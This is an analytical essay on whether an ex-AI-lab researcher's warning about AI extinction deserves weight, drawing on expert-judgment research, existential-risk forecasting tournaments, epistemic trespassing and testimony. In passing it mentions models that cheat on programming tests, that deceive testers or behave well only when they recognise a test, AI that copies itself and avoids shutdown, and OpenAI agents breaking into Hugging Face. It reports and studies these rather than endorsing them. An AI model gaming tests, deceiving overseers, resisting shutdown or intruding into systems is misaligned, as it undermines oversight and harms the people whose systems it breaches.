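Claims about how governments will respond to AI call for a different kind of expertise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock's complaint that people who warn of doom treat politicians as "game pieces" who will respond sensibly to careful arguments. The essay gives the example of Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of his company's AI for mass surveillance and for drones that operate without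 human control, Hegseth made a deal with OpenAI instead. Someone who had studied defence ministries might have been less surprised by this than an engineer. But political scientists have few close precedents to work from. The obvious ones are agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons, which differ from AI in ways that could matter a great deal.

### What Coxon's posts assert

The discussion so far has treated Coxon's warning as a single claim about extinction. Most of the 23 sentences in his seven-post resignation thread fall into four types.

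| Type of assertion | What Coxon wrote (shortened) | What would qualify someone to say it |
|---|---|---|
| Report of colleagues' beliefs | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade; executives express fear in private; many at OpenAI haven't taken in the stakes; Anthropic's staff have, but feel locked in a race | Having been there |
| Forecast | Superhuman systems will come soon and will be able to hack anything; no other human activity is as dangerous; the world isn't on track to prevent a global race | Knowledge of AI capabilities, of other dangers and of international politics |
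| Judgment of company conduct | Neither company is acting responsibly; entering the "endgame" is a "hubristic gamble" | Knowledge of what the companies do, and a defensible standard of responsibility |
| Policy proposal | Preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities | Knowledge of what a ban would achieve and cost, and a view about which risks are acceptable |

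The remaining sentences are facts about his career and appeals to other researchers. Coxon never describes in the thread how extinction would happen, and he makes hardly any technical claims about alignment. The closest he comes is asking his former colleagues whether they want to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". That implies that nobody has such an understanding, which is hardly controversial. Gao and colleagues, including Coxon, had written the year before that researchers "still understand very little" about how large language models work.

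About five of the sentences report what people at the companies think, including the one that made Coxon famous. It helps to assess such reports by treating him as a witness. Goldman describes sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby names the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. A juror can judge whether a witness had the opportunity and ability to see a crime, by asking whether he was at the scene and how good his eyesight is, without having any opinion about who committed it.

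Coxon had the opportunity because he worked at both companies. He also had the ability because he knew enough about AI to understand his colleagues when they discussed its dangers. What Collins and Evans call interactional expertise is enough for this. A receptionist who overheard the same conversations might misunderstand some of them, but she would still be a better witness to what OpenAI's executives fear than a brilliant alignment researcher who had never met them.

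In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the extinction forecast but accepts that Coxon can presumably testify to what is common, though not universal, thinking at the two companies. Coxon's short stay at Anthropic limited how much he saw there, but it would have limited an alignment researcher just as much.

Someone can accept Coxon's report of what AI researchers believe without sharing the belief. If hundreds of researchers fear extinction, they may all be mistaken, and how much their fear should count depends on what they know about each part of the claim. An objection about expertise is relevant to that question, but there it concerns the expertise of everyone whose belief Coxon reports.

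His judgments of company conduct are less well supported by what he saw. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he was worried about the future, when pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that he produced no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders who ignored warning signs. That complaint is reasonable if "neither company is acting responsibly" means that he witnessed misconduct. It has less force if he means that racing to build superintelligence is itself irresponsible, because the companies' behaviour is then largely public. The dispute in that case is over what responsibility requires, which years of alignment research wouldn't settle either.

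Forecasts about AI catastrophe call for different kinds of expertise. Working on pretraining prepares a researcher well to judge whether AI progress is slowing, but it doesn't prepare them to compare AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics. They would have to make that comparison to know that no other human activity is as dangerous as AI.

### The objection from missing domain knowledge

In the same essay, Marcus comes closer than most of Coxon's prominent critics to an objection about expertise. He defends Coxon against attacks on his character, but says that some of Coxon's claims are outside his expertise. The gap he has in mind is in knowledge of the world rather than of alignment. He sees little reason to think that people at AI companies have broad knowledge of how the world works, and he accuses those who predict doom of knowing nothing about war, although they are in effect imagining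 a war between humans and machines. He argues that even if a superintelligent system wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it would get from wanting that to killing everyone. He says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction explain this well.

Marshall agrees that most insiders who predict doom have "very, very little domain knowledge" of the areas from which they expect extinction to come. He also objects that employees who put the probability of doom at under 10%, over 10% or over 50% have no framework for estimating it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises news coverage for assuming that "since these are the people making the technology, surely they know best". It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who says that countering the technology companies' power takes many kinds of expertise.

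If this objection is sound, it applies to alignment researchers as much as to Coxon. Training a model not to deceive people teaches you no more virology than training it to predict text. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is for the whole claim, so it includes judgments about physical routes to catastrophe and about politics, which are both outside the field his title describes.

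Specialists in the dangers of AI have the same difficulty when they turn to international politics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for nuclear powers to monitor AI research and to attack countries that break a ban. In The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, the reviewer objects that this would stand a huge chance of starting a nuclear war. He adds that the two often admit to stepping outside their expertise and then make confident recommendations anyway. These are reviewers' opinions of one book, and Marcus's remark about war is an impression and not a survey. But the general point is hard to deny: people rarely learn epidemiology or diplomacy by working on neural networks. (Some people at the laboratories did learn biology or security first, and a company that tests its models for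 help with biological weapons needs them.)

A critic therefore can't use this objection to defend premise 2, because it implies only that pretraining researchers lack the expertise to judge the extinction claim, not that alignment researchers have it.

### Whether a general argument can do without a route

People who fear extinction reply that you can expect to lose to a much more capable opponent without knowing how it will win. An amateur who plays the best chess program can be sure of losing, but he can't name the move that will beat him, because only a much better player could. On this argument, it is as unreasonable to ask exactly how a superintelligence would kill everyone as it is to ask the amateur for that move.

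The blogger Scott Alexander relies on a similarly general claim about intelligence in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still, until at some point they exceed human beings. He says his argument depends on nothing more complicated.

Alexander is answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. This limit is easy to miss in chess, because a program knows all the rules and can examine millions of positions without touching a board. A system trying to develop a new weapon would have to test it. Someone or something would have to run the tests, which take time, materials and equipment, and other people might notice.

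Chess players also start with equal forces. The best program would lose to a competent amateur if it began with only a king and two pawns. An AI system would begin without a body or an army, in buildings whose electricity people supply. Soldiers, engineers and security specialists know something about how serious a handicap that is, and how quickly a clever system could overcome it through deception, payment or hacking. Checkmate ends a chess game, but losing control of the world to machines wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, so Marcus's demand for an explanation of the last step is fair even if the machines would win.

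The general argument is still a good reason not to treat a biologist's failure to think of a route as proof that none exists, especially if the opponent can think of things that biologists can't. But it is much better support for the claim that people would eventually lose control to machines that surpassed them at everything than for the claim that everyone could be dead within ten years, which also depends on how long each step takes. A weapon that requires 15 years of experiments is no danger within a decade unless greater intelligence can shorten the work. To estimate by how much, someone has to know what the experiments involve.

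### How much of the premise survives

Premise 2 fails whether or not the general argument works, because either way the claim calls for expertise beyond alignment. If the argument works, nobody needs to identify a route to catastrophe, and the danger depends heavily on how much more capable than people AI becomes and how soon, which pretraining researchers study. If the route does matter, biologists, security specialists and political scientists have knowledge that pretraining and alignment researchers mostly lack.

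A narrower premise is true, that alignment researchers usually know more than pretraining researchers about whether developers can make very capable systems pursue the intended goals. In the numerical example, a reader might reasonably prefer Hubinger's figure to Coxon's for that step. If Hubinger's were 60% and Coxon's 40%, the switch would raise the total from 5% to 7.6%. The reader would have no similar reason to prefer Hubinger's figure for how fast capabilities will grow, and might want somebody else's for the other two steps.

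The narrower premise also can't justify judging Coxon's whole thread. If he had written that a particular training method could never control a superintelligence, it would be fair to ask what alignment research he had done, and he could point to one paper. To assess his claim that executives express fear in private, it is more useful to ask which executives, how many, and exactly what they said.

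## Whether anyone has shown skill at forecasting AI catastrophe

Someone can know a lot about a subject and still predict it badly. A reader who prefers Hubinger's figure to Coxon's because Hubinger works on alignment assumes that alignment work makes people better at forecasting AI catastrophe. The third premise of the expertise-relevance argument depends on the same assumption, since there is little reason to discount outsiders unless insiders have some skill that outsiders lack.

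### When experts become reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often professional intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled judgment. The situation must offer cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

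Experienced nurses in a newborn intensive care unit satisfy both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, partly from signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A stock trader fails the first condition, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, its price would already have risen. Long-range political forecasters fail it too. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated and experienced experts made these forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers.

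Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that researchers disagreed about the quality of expert judgment because they were studying different kinds of work. His review found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at judging whether customers will pay what they owe and bad at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it. They also warn that people are poor at noticing where their own skill runs out, so an expert's confidence is little evidence of their accuracy.

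Prompt feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he spread the infection and made his predictions come true.

### Extinction, capabilities and misbehaviour

Nobody can have practised forecasting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say the subject has "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Even by waiting, we would learn very little about whose forecasts were better. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance over the next ten years, another gives it 0.1%, and you initially think each is equally likely to have the right figure. If humanity survives the ten years, the first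 forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so your confidence in the first should fall from 50% to about 47%.

Forecasts of what AI systems will soon be able to do come much closer to meeting the conditions, because pretraining researchers have fairly regular error curves and find out quickly whether a change worked. This should make them good at guessing how a slightly larger model will perform. It is less obvious that they can guess which skills models will have in three years, because the curves are a poorer guide to particular skills and researchers must wait three years to check their guesses.

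Alignment researchers also get quick feedback when they predict how a particular model will misbehave. They can guess in the morning that a model will cheat on a programming test and find out by the afternoon. But the next model may be trained differently and may not cheat. Models that recognise tests also create a problem like the physician's. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, it will seem to confirm a prediction that it is safe, and a researcher could collect such confirmations for years.

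People can make good long-range forecasts without having seen the event before. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas an astronomer who predicts an eclipse a century ahead relies on a theory that earlier astronomers tested on many other eclipses. People who expect an AI catastrophe also offer explicit arguments that anyone can examine, such as the comparison with a chess program. But alignment has no theory with a comparable record, so for now a specialist's extinction estimate depends heavily on personal judgment.

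### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes a tournament that the Institute, an organisation that studies prediction, ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives those two numbers the other way round, but she also counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80.)

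The participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. The Institute offered money for accuracy and for persuading others. Hadshar reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% among specialists and 2.13% among superforecasters. Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, these questions leave out futures in which people survive but lose control.

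The specialists in this sample were an unusual group. 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, according to readers who quoted the full report when discussing the announcement. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that the AI estimates depended partly on how dangerous participants find the world in general, and not only on their knowledge of AI.

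Disagreement about how soon powerful AI will arrive doesn't explain most of the gap, so a pretraining researcher who convinced everyone that AGI was coming would leave most of it in place. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, defined as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was still six times as high.

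In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think this makes sense if people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them soon. Participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

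The discussions may also have been too poor to persuade anyone. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another commenter cited drop-out rates of 51% for specialists and 19% for superforecasters, which means that many of the specialists who might have persuaded others had left.

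The exact percentages also call for caution because estimates can depend on how the question is asked. When the Institute surveyed members of the public, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if it asked for odds (such as "1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. An Institute employee said that the size of this effect had surprised the team and that he expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the AI specialists and the superforecasters.

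Because the outcomes won't be known for decades, the Institute also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this best were less worried. Among AI specialists, the top fifth, only five people, gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. Hadshar explains that superforecasters scored well mainly because they predicted other superforecasters' answers, and many of them may have discussed forecasts together before. Their scores are therefore doubtful evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe.

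### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own domain were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue.

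AI was the subject on which the groups differed in an interesting way. These are the probabilities they gave to what later happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

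Both groups expected slower progress, but the specialists were less wrong. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally before the Olympiad result should afterwards have been about 79% confident that the specialists had the better forecast (8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3)). That result is much stronger evidence about who can forecast capabilities than ten years of survival would be about who can forecast extinction.

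Multiplying the ratios for all four results would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, but that would greatly overstate the evidence. All four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one success than to four.

The specialists may also have done better on AI because they generally expect technology to advance quickly. In climate technology, that expectation made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median specialist had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Specialists also predicted that machines would capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and superforecasters predicted 32 times as much. The specialists on the two subjects may have been different people, but both groups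 expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and this helped only on AI, where change was fast.

The Institute's comparison treats AI specialists as one group, so we can't tell whether people who build models or people who study their safety forecast more accurately. Only about 30 AI specialists answered the extinction question. Dividing them by subfield would leave groups so small that one or two accurate guesses could determine which subfield looked best.

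The Institute has since begun surveying a panel of experts repeatedly about AI progress. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The tournament's specialists made the same mistake, and the newer panel had several more years of fast progress to learn from. So the typical AI expert doesn't seem to have shown much skill even at forecasting capabilities, where the conditions for learning are fairly good. Experts aren't necessarily underestimating the chance of extinction too, though faster progress would leave less time to work out how to control the systems.

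The Forecasting Research Institute also used the scores to check whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of the various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

This result is weaker than it looks as evidence that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions. Many of the 38 questions were about topics such as hydrogen and bioweapons, and a forecaster could do well on those without understanding AI. More importantly, the worried and unworried participants mostly expected the same near future, so short-range outcomes could do little to show which group to believe about long-range questions. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the full report's finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between those most and least concerned about AI.

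### Looking for the point of disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to solve this problem by asking 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find near-term questions on which they did disagree. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (which paid for the study) and others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, but the other two were domain experts, so knowing the subject doesn't guarantee worry.

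The worried participants and the sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking. The median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments had little effect on those three.

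The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their views stayed so far apart. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. They disagreed about how long it would then take for AI to become far more capable than people at everything, how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

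Pretraining researchers know something about the first of those disagreements, and alignment researchers know something about the second. Judging the other two requires the kind of knowledge that Marcus accused people in AI of lacking.

Participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar testing organisation would find that an AI could do things like copy itself independently and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would be expected to shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

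An example from the study shows why the effect is so small. A sceptic gives a 1% chance to catastrophe and a 20% chance to some warning sign appearing by 2030. If the sign appears, he will raise his estimate of catastrophe to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, he will lower it to 0.41%. Either outcome changes his estimate a lot in relative terms but leaves it far below 20%.

In 2023 the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. Some may have changed their minds since, for instance after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment, so evidence that would persuade one side often wouldn't interest the other. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) continued the search in *Conditional Trees*, where interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced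 75 more questions.

### What a good record on capabilities is worth

One could conclude from all this that nobody deserves deference on extinction. Consider the case of a pretraining researcher who has repeatedly predicted what the next model would be able to do but has never worked on alignment. She would be like the financial analysts Kahneman and Klein describe, who may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but can't tell whether its shares are underpriced. On this view, her predictions about the next model would deserve attention, but her estimate of extinction risk would deserve almost no weight. The same would be true of an alignment researcher's estimate, so the pretraining researcher's lack of alignment experience would put her at no disadvantage.

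It is reasonable to give people who have been right about nearer questions some trust on a farther question that depends partly on those nearer ones. Extinction within a decade requires very capable systems within a decade, and someone who correctly predicted how capable the last four models would be is probably worth hearing on whether such systems will arrive. In the invented estimate used earlier, raising the chance of such systems from 60% to 80% because of her forecast would raise the chance of extinction from 5% to 6.7%. If she also thinks that nobody will be able to control the systems, her record on capabilities is no reason to agree. An alignment researcher who had correctly predicted which models would deceive their testers would be more worth hearing on control, at least for systems similar to today's.

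This second view seems right about the individual parts of the claim, but the first seems right about the overall probability of extinction. There is no evidence yet that people with better records on near-term questions estimate that probability more accurately, and the tournament was a first, rather weak test of this.

The kind of record she has also matters, because a few correct predictions can be luck. If 1,000 researchers each made five predictions by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right, and journalists would call those 31. She should have written her predictions down in advance, and they should have been more accurate than the simple rule that current trends continue, which most tournament participants couldn't manage. Coxon's three years in pretraining gave him plenty of feedback on how models improve, but neither his job nor Hubinger's amounts to a forecasting record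 of this kind.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. For example, specialists gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn from comparing the new scores with the old ones whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight, and whether the best forecasters over eight years are more worried about extinction or less.

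## When a speaker's specialty should change how much we believe them

Premise 3 of the expertise-relevance argument holds that an assertion from outside a field carries little or no weight on that field's questions. Even if alignment researchers forecast catastrophe better than pretraining researchers, that wouldn't establish the premise, because a person can know less than the specialists and still know enough to be worth hearing. How much to discount what they say depends on what they claimed, what reasons they gave, and how their claim came to our attention.

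### Epistemic trespassing

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against atomic weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested this and found no benefits of that kind, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as a model case. Ballantyne defines an epistemic trespasser as someone who is competent in one field but passes judgment on questions in another, where they lack the experts' evidence, skills, or both.

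Ballantyne thinks most trespassing is harder to spot than Pauling's because it happens on "hybridized questions", which people can answer reliably only with evidence or skills from several fields. Working out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Whether AI will kill everyone within a decade is also a hybridized question. Someone who answers such a question using only the evidence and skills of her own field may not notice that she is trespassing.

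Ballantyne argues that once the trespasser does notice, she has a reason to lower her confidence unless she has a good defence. The reason concerns how she reached her belief and isn't direct evidence that the belief is true or false. He contrasts her with a mechanic who knows two reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes hours. The mechanic can run just the quick test. The trespasser can't excuse herself in this way, because she knows that the question needs more than her own field's methods.

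Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might give and thinks that each will seldom succeed. She might say that the other field has no relevant evidence, as Ballantyne says of astrology, but it is easy to unfairly dismiss research one doesn't do. She might say that her own evidence settles the matter, but then she has to explain why well-informed people still disagree about it. Or she might say that her skills carry over to the other field. A pretraining researcher would most naturally choose this last defence, since alignment researchers study the same networks with much of the same mathematics.

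Psychologists have studied when skills carry over from one problem to another. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at a target under water. Some had first learned how water bends light, and when the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit it again. In another study, professional historians and high school students tried to explain a battle of the American Revolution from contradictory documents. Historians of other periods and places did worse than specialists in American history, but the historians as a group did much better than the students. People can also apply a skill to a problem it doesn't fit. When researchers told middle school students that a ship held 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number, even though the problem didn't include enough information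 to work out his age.

Ballantyne concludes from such studies that skills transfer less well the more the new task differs from the old one, and that people without a track record in the new field should doubt that their skills have transferred. A pretraining researcher who judges alignment work is probably most like the historians. He will do worse than Hubinger but better than most newspaper columnists. When he judges epidemics or diplomacy, he may be closer to the children adding up the sheep and goats.

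Ballantyne describes several acceptable ways to cross into another field. The trespasser can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion. She can limit her confident answers to narrower questions that her own field can settle. She can speak conditionally. For example, a pretraining researcher might say that *if* nobody learns to control very capable systems, companies will soon build some that nobody can control. She can investigate the other field's questions without holding confident opinions about them. And she can work with someone from that field who tests her answer and finds it sound. Ballantyne calls this an "easement", after the legal right to cross someone else's land.

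When Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here", he gave Coxon some standing to make the part of his warning that concerns alignment. That standing was limited, since Hubinger's comment came a day after the posts and he didn't explain how he reached his own estimate.

Ballantyne's critics think he is too strict. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, treats his essay as a 24-page argument that people should stay in their intellectual lane, and raises the question of who gets to draw the lanes. The first complaint is a little unfair, because Ballantyne suspects that we must trespass to answer most important questions. The second is a real difficulty, because he defines a field as a set of questions. That set can be as narrow as one likes, so a critic can nearly always define the field to exclude the speaker. If Coxon had spent ten years on interpretability,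 someone could still object that he had never studied deception.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that people have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the specialists' opinions, and the shape of their debates, very seriously when forming a view. This seems a fairer test for Coxon than his job title. A pretraining researcher who has followed the arguments among alignment researchers, and knows which of them disagree and why, meets it better than one who has read only the slogans.

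All of this advice is for people who make judgments outside their own field. A listener has to decide whether Coxon's saying something should change her own mind, not how confident he should be. An overconfident speaker can still be informative. For example, a neighbour who is far too sure that it's your car alarm going off may be right often enough to make it worth looking out of the window.

### Questions for an expert source

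In *On a Razor's Edge*, the logician Douglas Walton (2014) sets out the usual form of an argument from expert opinion: a source is an expert in a subject and asserts something within that subject, so the assertion is true. He considers this a reasonable argument for accepting the assertion provisionally, but says the listener should be ready to withdraw her acceptance if the argument doesn't withstand six questions.

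| Question | What it asks | Coxon on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is the source as an expert? | Three years of pretraining research at two leading companies, and part of one interpretability paper |
| Field | Is the source an expert in the field that the claim belongs to? | Partly, since the claim belongs to several fields |
| Opinion | What did the source say that implies the claim? | His best-known sentence reports what AI developers believe, which doesn't imply that they are right |
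| Trustworthiness | Is the source personally reliable? | He gave up shares when he left, though some critics suspect a campaign |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Some do, and others put the risk far lower |
| Backup evidence | Does the source have evidence for the claim? | He points to models that recognise tests and to recent security incidents, neither of which comes close to showing that extinction is likely |

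Someone who uses the expertise-relevance argument asks only the field question. Coxon's answer to that question is mixed, and he does at least as badly on other questions in the table. Stanciuc reports Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, but adds that plenty of serious researchers give a far lower figure, some of them effectively zero, because they don't think AI research is heading for the necessary jump in capabilities. That disagreement is a better reason to hesitate over the extinction claim than Coxon's specialty is.

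According to Walton, when a critic questions an appeal to an expert, sometimes the person relying on the expert must answer, and sometimes the critic must first produce evidence. Coxon's supporters rely on his expertise, so it seems reasonable to expect them to say what he is an expert in. It also seems reasonable to expect someone who calls the warning a "psy op" to support the accusation before anybody has to rebut it.

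A successful challenge can either cut the link between the evidence and the conclusion or give a reason to think the conclusion false. Walton explains the difference with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. If an object looks red to you, that is a reason to think it is red. If you then learn that a red light is shining on it, you can no longer judge its colour by how it looks, but it may still be red. Pollock calls the news about the light an "undercutter". A photograph of the object in daylight, looking white, would be a "rebutter", because it is a reason to think the object is not red.

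Coxon's work in pretraining is at most an undercutter, a reason to give less weight to what he says about AI risk. The unspoken last step of the expertise-relevance argument is to move from "he isn't an expert on this" to "so it probably won't happen". People who take that step mistake a reason to discount his testimony for evidence that his claim is false.

### When questioning the speaker is a fallacy

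An *ad hominem* argument is directed against a person instead of what they said. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, considers such arguments often reasonable, although logic textbooks traditionally list them among the fallacies. For example, it is useful for a lawyer to ask a witness about his past lies, because the jury has to rely on his word. One of Walton's tests is what the critic concludes. A critic can fairly say that a speaker deserves less weight, but goes too far in saying that everyone should reject the claim whatever other evidence exists.

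In one of his examples, a mother tells her son not to smoke because it is unhealthy, and he replies that she smokes. Her smoking gives him reason to question her sincerity, but he would be wrong to conclude that her argument is worthless. She might have shown him evidence of what smoking does to the lungs, and her own habit doesn't change that evidence.

*It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) describes a case closer to the complaint about specialties. A grandson argues that the regime in a distant country is immoral because of its racist policies, and that someone should replace it. His grandfather dismisses the argument because the boy has never been there. Krabbe and Walton class this as an attack on the speaker's "lack of insight". They consider all such attacks fallacious in a critical discussion, meaning one that aims to resolve a disagreement through argument,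 because they tend to end the discussion instead of advancing it.

The grandson had given a reason that either of them could check by looking up the country's laws, without going there. If he had instead said, without a source, that people in the capital were too frightened to talk to strangers, it would have been fair to point out that he had never visited. Krabbe and Walton accept that questioning a speaker's credibility can be legitimate when hard evidence is short and people have to depend on testimony.

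If someone cites Coxon's opinion as the reason to believe that nobody can align a superintelligence, it is therefore reasonable to reply that he works on pretraining, but that is a poor reply to test results, even if he posted them.

Krabbe and Walton also describe how people with something at stake can be criticized whatever they say. In their example, Wilma sits on the board of a coal company. If she says that people exaggerate the problem of acid rain, her critics call her biased. If she says the problem is serious, they ask why she works for a company that causes it. A pretraining researcher who owns shares in an AI company is in the same position. Critics can accuse him of protecting his investment if he calls AI safe, or of hypocrisy for building it if he calls it dangerous. Coxon escaped the charge of hypocrisy by resigning, but critics then pointed out that he had been at Anthropic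 for only four months.

Krabbe and Walton's solution is that such an attack can fairly put the burden on the speaker, as long as the speaker has some way to meet it. Wilma could meet it by citing an independent investigation. You can apply the same test to a critic of Coxon by asking what Coxon could show to satisfy them. If nothing would be enough, the critic isn't asking for better evidence or more relevant experience.

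### What testimony does to a probability

Premise 3 is about how much weight to give a speaker's warning, which probability theory can make exact. The likelihood ratio of a warning is the probability that the speaker would give it if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would give it if the danger were not real. Multiplying your prior odds that the danger is real by this ratio gives the odds you should hold after hearing the warning.

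Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then hears a researcher warn of it. She thinks someone in his position would give that warning with a probability of 60% if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her odds rise to 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14%.

Now suppose she learns that his work is only loosely connected to the danger, and lowers the first probability from 60% to 24%. The ratio is then 1.2, her odds are 1.2 to 19, and her estimate is about 6%. If she decides that he learns nothing about the danger from his work, both probabilities are 20%, the ratio is 1, and her estimate returns to 5%.

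A speaker's lack of relevant expertise can cancel the effect of his warning but can't take the listener's estimate below the 5% she started with. When she hears what he works on, her estimate may well fall from 14% to 6%. This fall only reverses the part of her earlier increase that she shouldn't have made, though it may feel like learning that the danger is smaller than she thought. Epistemic trespassing harms listeners in the same way, by leading them to treat a ratio of 1.2 as if it were 3.

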